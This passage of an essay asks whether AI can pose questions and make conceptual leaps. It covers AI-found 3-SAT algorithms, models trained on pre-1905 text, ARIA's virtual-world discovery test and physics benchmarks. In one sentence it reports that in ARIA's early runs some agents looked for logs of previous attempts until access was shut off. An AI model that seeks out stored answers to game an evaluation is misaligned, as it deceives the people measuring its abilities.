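The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which 许 (2026) explains using switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. You have *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to decide whether you can set the switches so that every rule holds. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have about 1,000 settings and a few hundred have more than the observable universe has atoms. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be written in this form.

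Some algorithms avoid trying all 2^*n* settings, but before October the best still took about 1.31^*n* steps, or roughly 2^(0.39*n*). Impagliazzo and Paturi hypothesised in 1999 that such improvements have a limit, meaning that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles. Under a stronger version of the hypothesis, the advantage over trying every setting shrinks to nothing as rules are allowed to name more and more switches.

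Computer scientists used the hypothesis widely, but that did not mean they were sure it was true. They proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem has no fast algorithm", and Gasarch had just published a book on such results with two co-authors. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) said that nobody could be completely confident the strong version was true, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. The ordinary hypothesis claims less, so it was more likely to be true.

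OpenAI's model found an algorithm that beats it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time, leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, as

2^(O(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))).

The O allows for a constant multiplier. The important part of the exponent is the fraction that multiplies *n*, (log log *n*)/√(log *n*). As *n* grows, this fraction shrinks towards zero and eventually drops below any *c* you choose, which the hypothesis ruled out. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a multiplier of 1, it falls to one half only when *n* is 2^256, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

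The actual algorithm is even further from practical use. Using the paper's own settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The refutation also leaves many of the theorems' conclusions open, since a problem can be hard even if the old reason for thinking so no longer holds.

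An Anthropic model found a similar algorithm independently. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that the model did this on 16 October with "no human input", in 14 million tokens of output (around ten million words). The paper cites several works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, as well as the expected ones on satisfiability. If the algorithm draws on the work on octonions, it is a good example of connecting fields that had little to do with each other.

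Anthropic does not say who set the task, and "no human input" presumably describes the search. Either way, choosing this problem took no originality, since it had been a well-known open question for decades. Impagliazzo and Paturi had in a sense already raised the doubt by calling their idea a hypothesis and inviting others to break it, whereas nobody had labelled the motionless earth a hypothesis for Copernicus.

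The result still counts against part of Wolf's argument, because a model that had read many papers assuming the hypothesis found that it was false. In another case, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that two *n* × *n* matrices could be multiplied in roughly *n*² steps, but OpenAI's AI proved in November that the right exponent is 9/4. Models can evidently contradict expert opinion when somebody gives them the question and a computer can check the answer.

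### Who asks the questions

People had posed every problem in the table before an AI worked on it. The results are too recent for any of them to have led to a new field.

The closest example came in August, when Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved a different result about the distribution of primes, which Anthropic calls "the unintended byproduct of that original request". Claude also offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes the result as significant progress on a related problem. Claude therefore moved to a target that nobody had given it, but this didn't open a new area.

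Human mathematicians often find new directions in this way. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a mathematician in Geneva, spent years failing to prove a conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. He writes in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) that the attempts produced dozens of ideas he later used elsewhere, and that work on a related problem revived a tool that many people now use.

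Others have also begun to use what the AI systems found. Within days of the 3-SAT result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out a consequence for another kind of computation. This is the best sign so far of people taking up an AI's idea, though the idea was a method for answering a question that people had posed.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues that theorems were never the main product of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he gives an example from his own work. One of his best theorems was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it simple. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that result made his reputation.

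This supports Wolf's view of which part of research is hardest. But the same example shows that concepts and proofs are difficult to separate, because the later proof needed the definition. An AI that proves hard enough theorems will probably have to invent some concepts on the way, and the strange code in the Unique Games proof may be one. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, a mathematician's account of using language models in research, however, Idrissi (2026) reports little evidence of AI building a whole theory. Idrissi mostly agrees with Bessis, but adds that knowing whether a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof explains nothing.

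In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) makes the simpler objection that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. It is important that people supplied the problems, but human mathematicians also learn from earlier work. Frank also compares mathematics to chess, as a matter of applying formal rules step by step. The rules of logic determine only which steps are allowed, not which of the countless allowed steps lead to a proof, and generations of experts had failed to find those.

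An essay in Asia Times argues the opposite, that AI will eventually be better than Tao at mathematics because computers are inherently good at it. But it says AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at deciding where to get lunch. In the 3-SAT search, AI already wrote ten million words of working on a single problem in a short time, which no human researcher can do. It is harder to say whether choosing a good problem is more like doing mathematics or more like choosing lunch.

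Training may explain why the answers have come first. Developers can reward a model whenever a proof checker accepts its answer, but they have no such checker for questions. Khot posed his question in 2002, and other researchers needed years to find out how much depended on it.

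## Relativity: can a model question what it was taught?

Wolf's model of a scientific revolution is special relativity, in which Einstein gave up the assumption that time runs the same for everyone. By the 1890s physicists had two very successful theories that did not fit together. In Newton's mechanics, someone who chases a beam of light at half its speed should see it pull away at only half its usual speed. But Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism contain a single speed of light. Most physicists took this to be its speed through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the earth's motion through the ether and could not detect any. In 1905 Einstein assumed that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving steadily, and worked out what had to change. If someone passes you at speed *v*, an event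 at your time *t* and position *x* happens for them at the time

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, their clock advances by eight seconds while yours advances by ten.

Wolf chose this example because of the "guts" it took to start from an axiom that defied common sense. The history supports his point even better than he says. Hendrik Lorentz had published essentially the same formula a year earlier, but he treated *t*′ as a mathematical device and went on believing in one true time. Einstein said that *t*′ was the time. Physicists already had the equations, but they still needed to doubt an assumption so obvious that hardly anyone had thought to state it. This also makes it hard to test whether a model can question what it was taught, since it could produce the right formula without Einstein's idea.

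### Tests that hide the answer

In a postscript to his essay, Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that should not be in its training data, to see whether it starts generating the right questions. He expected this to be hard, because developers train models on nearly everything people have written.

David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues worked out a similar idea in more detail in *The Einstein Test*, which Communications of the ACM published in May 2026. A committee picks a historical breakthrough and gives the AI system only what people knew before it. Experts tell the system which problem to work on and act as its research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the data. The system passes if its solution is "formally equivalent" to the historical discovery or better than it.

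The instructions and the pass mark are both harder to set than they look. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against hints that seem important only in hindsight, but for special relativity they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905, and it is a consequence of the theory, so the question would give away much of the answer. A system that reproduced Lorentz's equations and kept the ether might well count as formally equivalent, although it had missed Einstein's point.

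Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed another version of the test in February 2026. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes him as asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle, which says that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. A model with this cutoff would have read one of the theory's boldest premises. It would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, which is very hard, but the task would be a weaker test of whether it can doubt what it has read.

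Testing a model on a recent discovery, as Wolf suggested, avoids the need for a special one. Benrimoh and colleagues cite a case from 2025, when José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It proposed the explanation his team had reached but not yet published. However, the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023, and the system had access to that paper. The literature contains similar clues to most discoveries before anyone announces them.

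### Models trained on old books

Other researchers have trained models from scratch on old text alone. Michael Hla built GPT-1900 for his project Machina Mirabilis, and *GPT-1905* describes a follow-up whose training text stops just before Einstein's paper. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built Talkie, which has more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Does the period cover special relativity? |
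|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | About 22 billion tokens from before 1900 | No |
| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | About 40 billion tokens from before 1905 | No |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from before 1931 | Yes |

The figure for Talkie comes from its builders' announcement, *Introducing talkie*. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* gives 2.6 trillion, ten times as many, probably because of an error in converting a Chinese number. Talkie is a poor test of the question in that title, because newspapers and books widely discussed relativity in the 1920s. It is useful for other experiments, and its builders have measured the probability it assigns to descriptions of later events and tested whether it can learn to program from a few examples.

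Hla's experiment is much closer to Wolf's proposal. After the general training, Hla trained GPT-1900 on old physics texts and then on contradictions, meaning observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which documents one version, lists among them the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, however bright it is. The model had to reason about why the physics it was trained on failed. Hla reported glimpses of the right ideas, such as light coming in definite quantities of energy, but the model did not produce a working theory.

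Even the glimpses are hard to interpret because of leakage, in which later knowledge gets into a model that should not have it. A library may catalogue a 1950 reprint under its original date, or an old book may carry a modern introduction. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that the standard GPT-1900 saw some text from after 1900, and describes a stricter version trained without it. Rewards can also leak later knowledge, because grading informed by how physics turned out, whether by a person or a program, will push the model towards modern ideas. Hla also chose the contradictions, so the model did not have to identify which of the thousands of odd results of its day were important.

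GPT-1900 is so small that its failure is weak evidence about the largest models. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as GPT-1900 was trained on. A model of GPT-1900's size often loses track of an ordinary argument, so its failure to invent relativity is no surprise. More computing power won't easily fix this, because far less text survives from before 1905 than people have since put online. For now, every model that can reason well has been trained on text that explains relativity.

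### Zahavy's argument that models cannot jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the problem is about more than size. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds: deduction, which applies a rule to a case; induction, which finds a general rule in many cases; and abduction, which invents an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but says they have no mechanism for abduction.

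Zahavy's example is general relativity. He argues that Einstein could not have reached it by induction, because the data gave almost no reason to look for a new theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its errors would have found almost none. Einstein could not have deduced the theory either, because he lacked the premises. He found the crucial one by imagining how it would feel to fall off a roof. Language models have no physical experience to imagine with, so Zahavy concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of such a jump. He proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act and see what happens.

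The conclusion doesn't follow. Even if Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining a fall, that doesn't rule out other routes, and Zahavy reports no experiment in which a model looks for one. He also concedes that an AI could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time, much as it finds a bug in a program, and that current systems could in theory eliminate a wrong assumption by trying different subsets of the axioms. Together, these two steps come close to what Einstein did for special relativity, provided that absolute time is among the assumptions the system tries dropping.

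Zahavy also accepts that ARC puzzles require abduction. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, guesses the hidden rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved about 85% of the second version of the test in February 2026, shortly after Zahavy's paper came out. He says the puzzles leave out the physical imagination Einstein relied on. His claim would then be that models lack physical experience, which is much narrower than the claim that they lack abduction.

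His point about errors still holds. Einstein wanted a new theory of gravity largely because he disliked having one kind of physics based on forces acting at a distance and another based on continuous fields. Rewarding a model only for accurate predictions would not encourage it to look for a new theory for that reason, although a person could ask it to look for theories that fit together badly. This is close to Wolf's complaint about obedient students, and it concerns what developers reward more than what a model can do.

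### Orbits and invented laws

Mullainathan, the MIT computer scientist who saw a conceptual advance in the Erdős result, has tested whether accurate prediction leads a model to the law behind the data. In *What has a foundation model found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and two colleagues trained a small model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, and searched for a simple formula that matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

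*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant. The formula they recovered from the model was nonsense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits and not much else. General-purpose language models of 2025 also failed to reproduce Newton's law when the team showed them some of the forces and asked for the rest.

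This is a good reason not to treat accurate predictions as a sign of understanding. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can find laws, because the team asked the models for numbers and did not let them experiment. Kepler also described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing Newton's law.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, ran a test in which an AI system could do experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules unlike those on earth. An AI system called Albert explored them with three to six fictitious instruments. Copies of a language model worked in a loop. One proposed hypotheses, another picked the most useful one to test, and a third carried out the experiment.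 Albert had up to 24 hours in each world.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal rules but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in physics, genetics or ecology. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most 18 of roughly 25 rules. The scoring was also lenient, because ARIA counted the best of three runs in each world and did not deduct points for wrong rules. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts until ARIA shut off access.

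These results still count against the idea that models can only fill gaps in what people already know. The rules in ARIA contradicted earthly science and were hidden from the models, which found many of them by experiment. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with 43 theoretical physics problems about what follows when the usual conditions change. Five models solved between 19% and 74% of them without outside help. But in both tests somebody else had changed the rules and set the task, whereas Einstein lived in a world where the old rules appeared to work.

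### Measuring research taste

Research taste is skill in judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Two tests in 2026 seem to have given conflicting results on whether AI has it.

In August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) published *TASTE*, a test in which a model is given two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Across 92 pairs, the best model's picks matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match the labels on at least that many pairs, about 55, roughly one time in 25. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test on three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

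In October, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reported a very different result in *TasteVal*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared it on each task with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts, and found it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. By their measure, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

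Both results can be true, because the tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, a model has a goal, tries something, sees the result and adjusts. In TASTE, it has to judge whether a project is worth doing before there are any results to learn from. A researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment but poor at choosing a field to work in. TasteVal measures the skill Amodei needs AI to have to shorten a chain of experiments, at least if that skill carries over from computers to laboratories. TASTE comes closer to measuring Wolf's idea of asking the right question.

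TASTE has a drawback as a measure of revolutionary thinking because it treats the experts' preference as the correct answer. A model would lose a point for seeing merit in an idea they had wrongly dismissed. Nothing suggests that this explains the models' low scores, but higher scores would not have answered Wolf, because they would only have shown closer agreement with the experts.

### What AI has done for physics

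AI can now do most of the calculating in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems, each of which would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. It still solved 92% without internet access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the literature. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90%. When the organisers showed it the human answers it had failed to match, it responded with arguments that those answers were wrong, and it was right about all of them except one trick question.

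Astra didn't back down as a yes-man would have, but it was correcting mistakes in calculations, not doubting a theory. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an existing result with known techniques. They point out that calculation comes after someone has constructed a theory, found the right question to ask about it and made that question calculable. They wrote that, as of October, AI agents working alone had not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

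Models do much worse when they have to carry out a whole project. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, in which an AI agent reads the literature, plans the work, does it and writes a paper. The best of the 26 setups tested passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. Reviewers who read the attempts blamed the failures more on loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition than on gaps in knowledge.

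Low physics scores should be treated with some caution, however. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) reports that physicists at Yale rechecked popular physics tests on which leading models had scored between 32% and 47%, and found that the tests were faulty and the models were close to the top. Sous still thinks the hardest part of physics is deciding which calculations matter. In 1983, for instance, Robert Laughlin explained a strange electrical effect by guessing a formula for the behaviour of a huge number of electrons, which no computer could have worked out directly. He won a share of a Nobel Prize for it.

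Physicists have still adopted AI quickly. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Claude Opus in recent papers, and that Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin runs agents around the clock. Karch, who wrote one of the faulty answers in TheoPhysEval, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it produces comments on nearly every one.

Some physicists expect much more. In a debate covered by Physics World, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz said that people working with AI could produce "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one". The astrophysicist Janna Levin is hurrying to finish a project before AI can do it, according to Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo antes das máquinas*, a translation of a New York Times report by Kenneth Chang. Other researchers told Chang that AI does not yet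 have the taste to choose questions worth asking.

The same report explains why physics may not follow mathematics. A theory can be consistent and still be false, so physicists need telescopes and particle colliders to find out which theory describes the world. For example, Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915 and could explain Mercury's orbit at once, but astronomers did not confirm his prediction of how the sun bends starlight until the eclipse of May 1919.
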